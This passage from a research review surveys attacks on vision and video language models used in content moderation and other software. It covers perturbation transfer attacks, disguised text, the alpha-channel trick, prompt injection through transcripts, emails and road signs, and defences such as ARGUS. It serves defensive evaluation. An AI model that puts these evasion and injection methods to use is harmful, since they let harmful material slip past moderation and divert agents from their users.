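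All four targets were open models built on the same small language model, Vicuna-7B. The study shows that perturbations can transfer between video language models, but it did not test a commercial service.

### Closed models, tested on still images

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which makes small changes to an image so that a model describes a different image chosen by the attacker. In tests on 100 images, the paper reported success rates of 95% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, 94% against OpenAI's o1, and 78% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rates were much lower against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%). Newer models have since replaced all of these.

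To measure success, the team had the target model caption both the altered image and the picture it was supposed to resemble. A language model then rated how similar the captions were from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. According to the rating instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the captions share a general theme but differ in their descriptions. In a larger test with 1,000 images, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 86.8% of the time at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 39.9% at 0.7.

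Someone who only wants to hide the original content may not need a caption that closely matches the chosen picture, so the stricter thresholds could understate that risk. The similarity score also does not directly measure whether the caption still mentions the original content, and a caption might do so even if it resembles the chosen picture.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and required a score above 0.5. Their method, O-Attack, uses the same three public encoders as M-Attack but compares features at several late layers instead of only the last. The team had found that the surrogate's features sometimes resemble the target's more closely before the last layer.

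On 1,000 images, O-Attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten models that the paper calls frontier commercial models. The paper elsewhere describes four of the ten as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Success rates ranged from 62% against MiMo V2.5 to 86% against Grok 4.3, and averaged 81% across GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. For the Claude and Gemini models, the paper cites pages about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which are not their makers' largest models.

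The next table gives success rates at the 0.5 threshold. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, and the rest from Nie and colleagues.

| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38% | 81% |
| Claude 4.6 | 43% | 82% |

Both teams drew their original images from the same public collection, but other details of the tests may differ, so comparisons between the first three rows and the rest are rough. M-Attack did worse on the newer GPT model than on the older one but much better on the newer Claude model, so one version's resistance to an attack doesn't guarantee that later versions will resist it. Comparisons within the lower three rows are more reliable, and they show that a better method roughly doubled or more than doubled the success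 rate without any new access to the targets.

In a test closer to content moderation, Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, a model described a violent image as people walking near a wall. The test used general-purpose models answering a question, not a platform's complete moderation system. The reported rates cover only unsafe images, so they do not measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe ones.

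More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. This may be because the model reasons about what its encoder has already extracted, so it cannot recover visual evidence that the perturbation has changed. Li and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their results with older reasoning models.

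*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports results from a different set of closed models, which show that the image findings do not depend on a single method. However, the makers of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the O-Attack tests have all released newer models since, and only new tests can show whether the attack works on those.

### From still images to video

None of these studies tested a perturbed video on a closed language model. Attacks that work on images could plausibly work on video too, since a video language model encodes frames much as it would pictures. Huang and colleagues' results support this, because they computed their perturbations on a still-image model and used them against video models. But video attacks face some additional obstacles.

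The attacker needs to alter most of the frames that the model samples. Huang and colleagues tested this with a white-box attack on Video-LLaMA, which samples eight frames. The attack succeeded 23% of the time with an average of 1.4 altered frames, 34% with four, and 64% with all eight. A single altered frame would probably achieve little against a service that samples 120.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on one high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, computing a separate perturbation for each of 120 frames would take about eight hours. Copying perturbations between similar frames would reduce that considerably, so computing time alone is unlikely to deter a determined attacker.

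Commercial services such as Gemini also represent video frames in much less detail than still images. The coarser representation might blur a perturbation until it no longer works. But it could instead help the attacker, since *Still There, No Longer Seen* described altered images that fooled a model only after token compression. The image results do not show which effect would be larger in video.

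In 2025, researchers made a more recent closed model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read a different video from the one a viewer sees. That model has also been superseded. The attack used the alpha channel, which in some video formats stores a transparency value for each pixel alongside its colour. If a player applies the transparency and an AI system ignores it, the viewer and the system can get different pictures from the same file. The attack exploits how a service decodes files and did not depend on a perturbation, so it is little evidence of whether perturbations would transfer to the service's model.

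### Would recompression remove the effect?

Platforms normally re-encode uploaded videos, discarding detail within each frame and storing mainly what changes between neighbouring frames. Both steps can damage an adversarial perturbation.

Recompression makes little difference to attacks that use ordinary edits, such as an inserted clip or a corner window. These edits have to remain visible to viewers, and compression that leaves them visible will generally leave the attack intact. The 2017 attacks on Google's API worked with videos in several compression formats. In defence tests by Zhu and colleagues, smoothing or compressing the sampled frames also did little against such edits.

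It is not known whether perturbations have worked against commercial services. Hosseini and colleagues inserted pictures instead, partly because they expected compression to filter perturbations out. They mention that Google's API resisted videos made up of adversarial examples, but they give no figures. Those perturbations may have failed because they did not transfer to Google's model, rather than because of compression.

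The closest measurement for video comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that lowering the resolution to 360p roughly halved the miss rate. However, they tested an open model, and lowering the resolution is a stronger intervention than re-encoding a video at its original size.

Tests with weaker perturbations give a rough idea of how well an attack might work after re-encoding removes part of the perturbation. When Huang and colleagues halved the permitted change to each pixel, their average success rate fell from 58% to 41%. The same reduction cut O-Attack's rate on six models from 81% to 48%. So if re-encoding only halved a perturbation's strength, much of its effect might survive. The comparison is loose because compression removes fine detail more readily than large shapes.

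The newer attacks might survive compression better than earlier ones. Nie and colleagues describe O-Attack's perturbations as containing coherent, object-like shapes, and those of several earlier methods as fragmented or made up of irregular fine patterns. Huang and colleagues repeat the same perturbation across neighbouring frames, which leaves fewer differences between frames for compression to discard. These properties don't establish that the perturbations survive, and the O-Attack experiments varied the size of the perturbation, the prompt and the reasoning effort, but not the compression.

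Compression may weaken perturbations if the moderation model receives the re-encoded copy that viewers will see, but it doesn't protect a model that runs on the original upload. If the platform converts every upload to a format without transparency before showing it to viewers or running the model, that should also remove the mismatch behind the alpha-channel attack.

Stronger compression removes real detail along with the perturbation, so a small harmful insert in the corner of the picture, which models already tend to miss, could become even harder to detect. A platform could measure this trade-off by running altered and unaltered videos through its upload process and comparing how often the model detects harmful content and wrongly flags harmless videos before and after re-encoding.

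## How far does fooling the model defeat a platform's moderation?

An altered video that fools a language model has passed only one of several checks. The platform may still recognise the file, treat the account that posted it as suspicious, or act on a viewer's report. The attack studies described above tested models and labelling services, not complete moderation systems. Anyone estimating how much harmful material an attack would keep online therefore has to rely on what platforms publish about their checks and on evidence of how people evade them.

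### The checks an upload meets

Meta has used hash matching, including the fingerprinting tool PhotoDNA, to detect known child sexual abuse material since 2011, according to its *Measures We've Put in Place to Fight Child Exploitation* (2026). Meta shares new fingerprints with other companies so that they can remove the same files. Fooling a language model does not affect this check, although a heavy edit might defeat both the model and the check.

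Some checks don't analyse the picture. Meta looks for accounts with suspicious combinations of behaviour and metadata, and tries to recognise banned people who open new accounts. It also blocks links to sites that host prohibited material, then searches for and deletes posts that contain those links. These checks can stop a video that every model classifies as harmless, but they probably work less well on an uploader with no history.

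Platforms mostly rely on classifiers and, increasingly, language models to moderate new footage. Viewers provide another check after publication. According to YouTube, any logged-in user can report a video, human reviewers examine reported videos around the clock, and creators can appeal most removals. Human reviewers should be the hardest to fool, because the attacks leave the harmful content visible to people. However, they can only judge videos that viewers or other checks flag.

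### A two-stage system at TikTok

In *Filter-And-Refine*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how TikTok added a language model to its moderation system. Running the model on every upload would have cost too much, so a cheaper model, the router, screens the uploads first. The team built a bank of high-risk example videos, some chosen by clustering and others by hand. The router converts each new video into a list of numbers, compares it with the examples, and passes on only the videos that resemble one of them. It filtered out 97.5% of the traffic, which would leave about 25,000 of every million uploads for the language model.

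The language model, which the team calls the ranker, then answers yes or no to a question about a type of violation. It belongs to the LLaVA family, as do three of the five models that Cao and colleagues fooled. The system takes the model's raw scores for the two answers, $\ell_Y$ and $\ell_N$, and converts them into a probability of "yes":

$$p_Y = \frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y} + e^{\ell_N}}.$$

TikTok can then choose the probability at which the system acts.

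In the TikTok experiments, training on moderation decisions raised a LLaVA model's F1 score from 31% to as high as 61%, compared with 37% for a conventional classifier. The F1 score combines the share of violations caught (recall) with the share of flags that are correct (precision). Most attack studies put a question to a general-purpose model, so they may start from a weaker moderator than a platform would use. The TikTok experiments did not address whether the same training also protects against deliberate edits.

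With an F1 score of 61%, the trained model would miss 39% of the violating videos it received at a threshold where precision and recall are equal, even without an attack. These videos were difficult cases because the router had already removed the ones that looked safe. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the complete system took 41% more automatic actions on average, and its precision improved by 19%.

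The F1 scores don't count violations that the router discarded, because all 50,000 test videos came from the router's output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router can cause missed detections. An uploader who gets a video past the router doesn't have to fool the language model. A few seconds of harmful footage in a long, ordinary video might get past it if the router's numbers mainly reflect the rest of the video, but this would have to be tested.

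### How much moderation is automatic

According to TikTok's quarterly figures, automated systems are taking over nearly all removals. The worldwide figures in the table come from IT-Online for late 2025, ARY News' *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026) for the next quarter, and allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya* for the latest.

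| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed automatically | Other removals | Reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87.0%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (96.7%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million |
| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 183.3 million (97.4%) | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |

The number of removals not credited to automation fell by more than three-quarters in six months. Part of that fall could reflect a change in what TikTok counts as automated. Safety specialists still review complex and disputed cases, including videos flagged after user reports, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. In TikTok's separate European Union report for the second half of 2025, automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Global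 Dating Insights.

User reports seem to contribute very little to removals. Of the videos TikTok removed in the latest quarter, it took down 99.5% before anyone reported them. The other 940,000 or so came down after a report. The automated systems may leave little for viewers to find. Viewers may also rarely report what they see, especially if they went looking for it. If viewers rarely report videos, reports would be a poor safeguard against those that fool the automated checks.

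None of these percentages measures how much harmful video TikTok misses. A video that gets past every check never enters the removal figures, so evasion could increase while the automated share kept rising. Meta's figures also leave out the content it missed. The company says it acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, and found over 97% of them before anyone reported them.

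Prevalence is a better measure of what gets through because it can capture material that the automated checks missed. It is an estimate of how much violating content remains on a service, based on labelled samples. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and procedures that affected how the samples were labelled. A change in labelling can therefore move the estimate by about half. Prevalence also does not separate deliberate evasion from ordinary errors.

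In March, Meta (2026) also announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and depend less on outside vendors. People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much prohibited adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The company wants AI to take on areas where offenders constantly change tactics, such as drug sales and scams. In those areas, accuracy on ordinary content is a weak guide to how well the systems will handle deliberate evasion.

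### What happens when one check fails

An invented example shows how much the other checks can compensate when the model is fooled. Suppose people upload 1,000 new harmful videos, none of which matches a known fingerprint. Three checks might stop them: a two-stage AI system like TikTok's, account signals, and user reports followed by human review.

The AI system catches a harmful video only if the router passes it on and the language model recognises it. If the router passes on 80% of the harmful videos and the language model recognises 75% of those, the system catches $0.80 \times 0.75 = 60\%$ and misses 40%. If an attack cuts the language model's recognition rate to 5%, the system catches 4% and misses 96%.

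Across the three checks, by contrast, one success is enough. Suppose account signals miss 60% of harmful videos and user reports miss 50%. If each check's misses are unrelated to the others', the share that gets past all three before the attack is

$$0.40 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.12,$$

or 120 videos. After the attack, it is $0.96 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.288$, or 288 videos. The AI system has almost completely failed, but the platform still stops 712 of the 1,000.

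In reality, the misses will overlap. A subtle video that confuses a model may also escape viewers' attention, and an uploader careful enough to disguise a video may be careful with the account as well. If the checks miss the same videos as far as their individual rates allow, the total miss rate equals the lowest of the three:

| | Misses are unrelated | Misses overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 120 videos | 400 videos |
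| After the attack | 288 videos | 500 videos |

An uploader who worked against all the checks could keep even more videos online. If account signals missed 95% of the videos, and reports missed 90% because the audience wanted to see them, 821 of the 1,000 would stay online.

Adding a second language model would help only if it made different mistakes, and the success of transfer attacks suggests that it often would not. Account signals and viewers' reports are based on different evidence, so they are better backups even if each is less accurate.

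The example also counts a video removed after a week the same as one blocked at upload. In the latest quarter, TikTok made 92.7% of its removals within 24 hours of posting. The other 7.3%, nearly 14 million videos, stayed up for longer than a day.

### Text that people can read and models miss

Much of the research on attacks uses material that researchers made themselves, but *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses images from people already trying to evade moderation. Its benchmark, SmuggleBench, contains 1,700 still images with harmful text that people can read but models tend to miss. The team gathered 1,100 of them from online communities that share such images and generated the other 600.

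Some images make the words hard for a model to recognise, for example by using messy handwriting or forming letters from the shapes in a landscape. Others leave the words legible but put them in an innocent-looking setting, such as a receipt. Three annotators checked each image, and the team kept it only if at least two could read the message.

The researchers asked each model to copy out any text it found and then decide whether the image was safe. They counted each "safe" verdict as a successful attack.

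| Model | Passed as safe | Harmful text copied out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, largest version | 90.4% | 31.1% |

Model size made little difference. The smallest Qwen3-VL version in the test passed 91.9%. In most cases, the models failed to read the message, even though the scoring required only that all the message's characters appear somewhere in the answer.

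However, GPT-5 often passed an image as safe even when it could read the message. Among the images that left the words legible in an innocent setting, it copied out the text in 45% of cases but passed 99% as safe. It may have missed the meaning, or it may have a high threshold for calling a short message unsafe. The headline rates can't show which explanation is right, because they include no comparison with the same messages in plain type.

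Li and colleagues tried two defences. They first gave the largest Qwen3-VL model more detailed, step-by-step instructions for examining an image. The share passed as safe fell from 90.4% to 83.2%, while the share of harmless images flagged rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. The instructions made no difference for words formed from the shapes in a scene, and 99% of these words still passed.

The second defence was to fine-tune a smaller, older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on half of the images and test it on the rest. The share of test images it passed as safe fell from 95.0% to 13.5%. But the share in which it copied out the hidden text rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%, so it was flagging many messages it still could not read. The researchers suspect it had mainly learned what such images look like. If so, a new style of disguise might undo much of the improvement.

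Fine-tuning also raised the share of harmless images wrongly flagged from 1.6% to 8.2%. For every million harmless uploads, that would mean about 82,000 wrongly flagged images instead of 16,000. The harmless images came from the open web. If few of them contained decorative lettering or visual puzzles, the error rate for innocent pictures of that kind could be much higher.

These results apply to still images and to models that newer versions have since replaced. Nie and colleagues tested newer models, but with computed perturbations, so their tests don't show whether those models are better at reading disguised text. Video could make such text harder to read, since services often keep less detail per frame than for a still image. It could also make the text easier to read if the text stays on screen while the camera or background moves, giving the model several different views of it.

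### False descriptions of unaltered videos

Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025) call their attack in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* "tri-modal" because it targets what a model sees, hears and understands. They left the picture and sound unchanged, but added misleading descriptions of both, and of the overall meaning, to the model's prompt.

They tested the attack on 1,009 YouTube Shorts of roughly 10 to 90 seconds. Four annotators labeled 55% of the videos inappropriate and the rest appropriate, under a definition that covered identity-based attacks and language about abuse or violence. Each model received five frames and a text version of the sound. It first explained what the video meant and then, without seeing the video again, classified it based on that explanation.

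Across ten models, the final verdict was wrong for between 77% and 95% of the videos. The errors went in both directions, as these four models show:

| Model | Inappropriate videos accepted | Appropriate videos rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 59% | 99% |

One false description was sometimes enough. Against GPT-4o mini, a false description of just the sound succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 91% for all three descriptions together.

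The figures include every wrong verdict, even any that the model would have given without the misleading text. It is impossible to say how many of these errors the attack caused without knowing the model's error rate when that text is absent. Random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so it can't explain error rates above 90%.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote both the misleading descriptions and the instructions around them, while an ordinary uploader can't write a platform's prompt. Uploaders do control the title, the caption and what people say in the video, and a platform may give some of that text to the model as context. An uploader could use it to present an abusive scene as a joke. The results don't show how often a misleading caption would work, but they are a good reason for a platform to treat uploaders' text as unreliable and to test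 its model with and without it.

### What people do to evade moderation

The best-known case involved hash matching. In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Facebook acknowledged that its automatic detection had not recognised the broadcast. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and after it had ended.

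Copies then spread faster than Facebook could match them. The company removed about 1.5 million in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of those at upload, so roughly 300,000 reached the site before being removed. It eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Facebook blamed a group of people who kept re-editing the video to defeat its systems, but also ordinary users who filmed their screens or shared excerpts, which unintentionally made the copies harder to match. Many different simple edits, none of which required computing a perturbation, were enough to strain a system that depended on resemblance to known files.

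*Stealthy Porn* (2019), by Yuan, Tang and colleagues, documented similar methods in sexual advertising. The researchers searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 that advertisers had distorted to evade detectors of explicit content, including Google's image service and an open model from Yahoo. The distortions were plainly visible, since the advertisers only needed the images to stay appealing to potential customers.

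Other offenders keep prohibited content out of the video or picture. Meta describes ads that look harmless but covertly direct people to illegal material elsewhere. An image model that classifies such an ad as harmless is correct about the picture, so the platform has to examine the wording, the account and the link's destination.

A platform's moderation can have serious gaps even when nobody is attacking its models. Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*, citing a report by Wired, describes more than 50 ads that researchers at the Tech Transparency Project found in Meta's ad library, dating from November 2025 to August 2026. The project's director said that the ads "made no effort to mask the images". Because the images were AI-generated, they may not have matched any known fingerprint. Meta replied that most of the ads had reached few people, that it had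 disabled many before Wired contacted it, and that many predated its newer detection technology.

These cases fit the argument of Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). An attacker with access to a model can compute a gradient to work out which pixels to change. The paper argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against computed attacks a priority. Its case studies include the phishing detector described earlier.

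The same probably holds for video, where simple edits are easy to make and survive recompression. An uploader can also try many versions and keep whichever stays online.

The evidence is biased toward visible evasion, though, because people can recognise a blurred or cropped image as an attempt to evade moderation, whereas a successful perturbation would look like an ordinary video that the system missed. Investigators would probably not notice it unless they were looking for it. Much of the evidence also predates the recent transfer attacks on closed models. Easier tools could make computed attacks attractive to people who could not have designed them.

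On balance, the argument is a convincing guide to what platforms should fix first. Simple edits have been used in practice, and Cao and colleagues showed that they can defeat video language models in most cases. The lack of confirmed perturbation attacks on platforms is much weaker evidence that none have happened. A platform could look for them by having people label a random sample of accepted uploads, then checking whether its model detects any of the videos it missed after small changes such as resizing.

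### Harmless videos made to look prohibited

An attacker may also want a platform to remove an innocent video, such as one posted by a critic or competitor. This is usually harder than hiding content, because the attacker has to influence a file that someone else uploads. It becomes more plausible when the uploader reuses someone else'sclip or template, or when an editor or contractor handles the video before publication.

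Laboratory results suggest that models are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Hosseini and colleagues made Google's service replace correct labels with descriptions of an inserted picture, and O-Attack made models describe images as something else. In the study by Mustakim and colleagues, misleading descriptions led the ten models to reject between 81% and nearly 100% of the appropriate videos, although these figures also lack a baseline. These results don't show that an attacker has caused a wrongful removal on a real platform.

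Having several checks makes this problem worse. If any one check can remove a video, each adds its own false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless videos, independently of one another, would together flag

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 3\%.$$

Requiring two checks to agree would reduce wrongful removals but let more harmful videos through. TikTok's AI system does something similar, since its ranker can clear videos that the router marked as suspicious. A platform could also require stronger evidence for more serious penalties. For instance, it could limit a video's reach after one automated flag but require human review before disabling an account.

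If the fingerprint of a harmless file entered a shared database of prohibited material, by mistake or through deception, every company using the entry could remove copies of the file. Those copies could also be reported to the authorities, since Meta states that it reports all child sexual abuse material its matching technology identifies. Careful human checks before a fingerprint enters the database therefore protect innocent users as well as the platforms.

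Platforms already wrongly remove many videos without any known attack. TikTok reinstated 6.3 million videos after successful appeals in the latest quarter, equal to 3.3% of the videos it removed that quarter, though some of the appeals may have concerned earlier removals. The number also excludes wrongly removed videos whose creators never appealed or lost their appeals. An attack that caused a few thousand removals would be hard to notice among so many, unless the platform investigated why its model had made each mistake.

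### An agent that tests Meta's defences

In October 2026, Meta announced that it had deployed a "red-teaming AI agent", software that attacks the company's own defences to find weaknesses. Meta added the agent and other measures to its ad review after investigating ads that led to child sexual abuse material. The agent is meant to identify new tactics used in child sexual exploitation before they become widespread.

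Meta gives no results, such as how many weaknesses the agent has found. It also does not say whether the agent tests video or how much freedom the agent has to try new approaches. The announcement is evidence that Meta considers automated testing worthwhile, but not that the testing has made its systems harder to evade.

An internal agent could still let Meta do what outside studies cannot, which is to send the same altered ad through its classifiers, link checks and account signals and record which of them fail together. Outside researchers usually test one model at a time. As in the invented example above, the joint failures determine how much harmful material remains online. Meta could make its claims easier to assess by publishing how often test ads pass every check, how quickly it fixes the weaknesses, and how many harmless ads the fixes block.

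## What else is at risk when software relies on machine descriptions of video?

Moderation teams expect people to try to deceive their systems, but other software often treats a machine's description of a video as fact. A label enters a database and then helps determine which videos appear in a search, which advertisements run beside them, or whether a security guard receives an alert. This software usually reads only the label, so it can't detect a mismatch with the video.

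Companies also tend to generate a description once and reuse it. If a model misses a fight in a warehouse recording, the fight will not appear in the alerts, the daily summary or any search someone runs a month later. The damage depends largely on whether a person watches the footage before anyone acts on the description.

### Search, recommendation and advertising

An uploader who can control a video's labels could make it appear in searches where it doesn't belong, or beside ads that its real content would rule out. Someone with access to a competitor's video file could make that video harder to find. The 2017 tests on Google's label service showed that correct labels could be replaced with false ones, but they didn't include a search engine or recommendation feed, so any effect on rankings is an inference.

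A wrong label would probably have a limited effect on a large platform, which can also use titles and viewers' behaviour. People who expected a cooking video and got a car advertisement would soon leave, which would suggest the label was wrong. A private archive may not have this other information. An editor who searches thousands of hours of footage by label alone has little chance of finding a mislabelled clip.

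### Summaries that people read in place of the video

A false summary can hide what a video contains or describe something that isn't there. Researchers have demonstrated the first problem on open models, which often left harmful clips out of their summaries. Perturbations have also made models' captions much less accurate. These attacks degrade a summary but don't let the attacker dictate its text.

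Software that relies on machine descriptions of video might also be vulnerable to prompt injection. In this attack, someone places an instruction in material that a model is supposed to analyse, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT in 2023, in Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. He added instructions to the transcript of one of his own videos and had ChatGPT read the transcript through an add-on. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he asked only for a summary, but ChatGPT also told a joke and called itself a genie.

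A more harmful version worked on email. IT Brew's *In summary, researcher demos prompt injection attack on Gemini* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Gemini's summary of a message included the attacker's false warning and a phone number for fake technical support. A video summary could plausibly carry a similar warning, since some services process speech and on-screen text, and readers who never open the video would have little reason to doubt the summary. The email test does not show how often this would work with video.

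### One public model inside many products

Developers seldom train a video system from scratch. Many adapt a video foundation model, a large model trained on general footage, to their own task. If the foundation model is public, an attacker can download it too. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether access to the public model is enough to attack the adapted systems without knowing their tasks.

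Let $f$ be the public model, which turns a video $x$ into features, and let $g$ be the component a company adds to turn those features into an answer. In the simplest design, the company leaves $f$ unchanged, and its system computes

$$y = g(f(x)).$$

As in the transfer attacks described earlier, the attacker alters the video to distort its features in $f$. The attacker doesn't need to know $g$, because any component that depends on $f$ will receive the distorted features. A weakness in one public model can therefore affect a sports analyser, a search index and a surveillance tool.

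A company can also fine-tune the public model $f$ by training it further on the company's data. The perturbation that works best on the public model may then not be the best one for the product. Lu, Yu and colleagues derive an expression for this mismatch, which is zero if fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged. The expression doesn't guarantee that the mismatch stays small in practice, so the evidence that products inherit the public model's weaknesses comes from the experiments.

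The team first attacked four systems that find actions in long videos and mark when each begins and ends. All four were built on VideoMAE, a public model that the attacker also used. The scores below, from the THUMOS14 test collection, are mean average precision, which measures how accurately a system identifies and times the actions. The standard attack is an older method that the team extended.

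| System | Public model in the system | No attack | Standard attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | unchanged | 50.4% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| TriDet | unchanged | 49.9% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| DyFADet | unchanged | 49.9% | 7.0% | 0.3% |
| AdaTAD | fine-tuned | 53.2% | 19.2% | 4.1% |

Most of the damage came from access to the right public model, since even the standard attack left the first three systems scoring about 7%. The fine-tuned system did somewhat better, but a score of 4% is still of little use, and the system differs from the others in design, so the comparison is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps.

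Randomly shifting, dropping and smoothing frames before analysis raised the average score under the new attack from about 1% to 13%. When the attacker prepared for these changes, the average was 10%.

In the other 23 of the study's 24 tasks, video language models answered questions, and the attack success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong. On a set of 20 tasks, the new attack averaged 42% against Video-LLaVA, ranging from 79% for recognising fine-grained actions to 8% for first-person navigation. Against LLaVA-NeXT it averaged 53%, barely more than the standard attack's 52%.

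In these tests, the attacker had the target's visual encoder but did not know the task. A company can make the attack harder by keeping its choice of encoder secret, although an attacker could still try the popular ones.

The team also tried altered videos on two commercial models, using a public encoder called SigLIP as the surrogate. On questions about actions, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% against GPT-5 mini. This is direct evidence that perturbed videos can fool closed models, whereas the tests on still images provided only indirect evidence. It is limited because the test covered a single task drawn from 100 videos, allowed pixel changes twice as large as in the main experiments, and used models that newer versions have since replaced. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since closed models do not always give the same answer to the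 same question.

### Surveillance footage

Someone who fools a surveillance system could keep a break-in from triggering an alert, or cause so many false alerts that guards begin to ignore them. The action-detection results are relevant because surveillance software performs much the same task. But the researchers altered stored video files, and a burglar normally can't edit the pixels in a live camera feed. Someone who has broken into the connection between the camera and the software could replace the footage instead.

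Systems that accept recordings from outsiders seem more exposed. For example, an insurer that uses a model to screen dashcam videos receives files that customers have had the chance to alter. No test described here traced an altered video to a missed alarm or a wrongly paid claim.

### Traffic lights and road signs

In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* showed how an attacker with full access to a model could change its response to a picture of a traffic light. NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, one picture of a red light and asked whether to stop or go. The model's output was "stop". NVIDIA then used the model's internal scores to compute a perturbation that changed the output to "go".

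As with the yes-or-no scores in TikTok's moderation system, the gap between the two scores determines the odds of one answer over the other. After four rounds of adjustment, "stop" still scored higher than "go", 13.1 to 11.8, for odds of nearly 4 to 1. After 20 rounds, "go" scored higher, 13.7 to 5.6, for odds of more than 3,000 to 1. The same method could also make the model answer "eject", which wasn't one of the options in the question. A designer who has planned only for "stop" and "go" may not know what the rest of the system will do with a third answer.

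The demonstration provides little evidence about cars on the road. It involved a single still image, a general-purpose model and an attacker who could edit the picture directly. NVIDIA also considers printed stickers made this way unlikely to work, because lighting, shadows and slight misplacement would make them ineffective, but it adds that attackers can design sturdier ones.

Attacks that use readable signs are less fragile because they don't depend on exact pixel values. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in the view of research systems that use a model to choose what a vehicle does next. The attack's highest success rates were 95.5% for an aerial tracking system, 81.8% for a driving system and 72.8% for simulated drone landings. On a small real robotic vehicle, it succeeded in at least 87% of tests.

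A sign with a plausible command didn't always change the model's behavior. In one example, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed. The researchers therefore used an automated search to refine both the wording and the appearance of the signs. They assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew the operator's prompt, which may not be true for a commercial vehicle. None of the tests involved a production car, where other sensors and conventional safety software might override the model.

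### Agents that act on what they watch

A software agent that misreads a video can act on the mistake, such as by opening a link, sending a message or making a purchase. Prompt injection may let an attacker choose that action. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) treats audio and video as an established route for such attacks, citing the YouTube transcript demonstrations.

In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often open models follow such instructions. They added a short clip of written text to videos and synthetic speech to audio recordings, then asked the models an unrelated question about the material. The models carried out the inserted instruction correctly in 28.2% of the video tests and 12.6% of the audio tests. Accuracy on the user's question also fell, from 37.6% to 25.4% for video and from 65.7% to 45.6% for audio.

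Warning the model about prompt injection made little difference for video, where it still followed 26.9% of the inserted instructions. For audio, the warning more than doubled the rate, to 27.9%. The researchers suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the instruction it was meant to ignore.

Editing the inserted text out of the video worked much better, leaving a rate of 1.5%, but took nearly ten minutes per video. The researchers found that a simple classifier could identify from a model's internal activations, with near-perfect accuracy, whether it was following the user's instruction or the attacker's. When their own defence detects an inserted instruction, it shifts the activations towards the user's request. If the classifier still indicates that the model is following the attacker, the defence replaces the answer with a refusal. This takes milliseconds and reduced the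 rate to 0.1% for video and zero for audio, without lowering accuracy on unaltered material.

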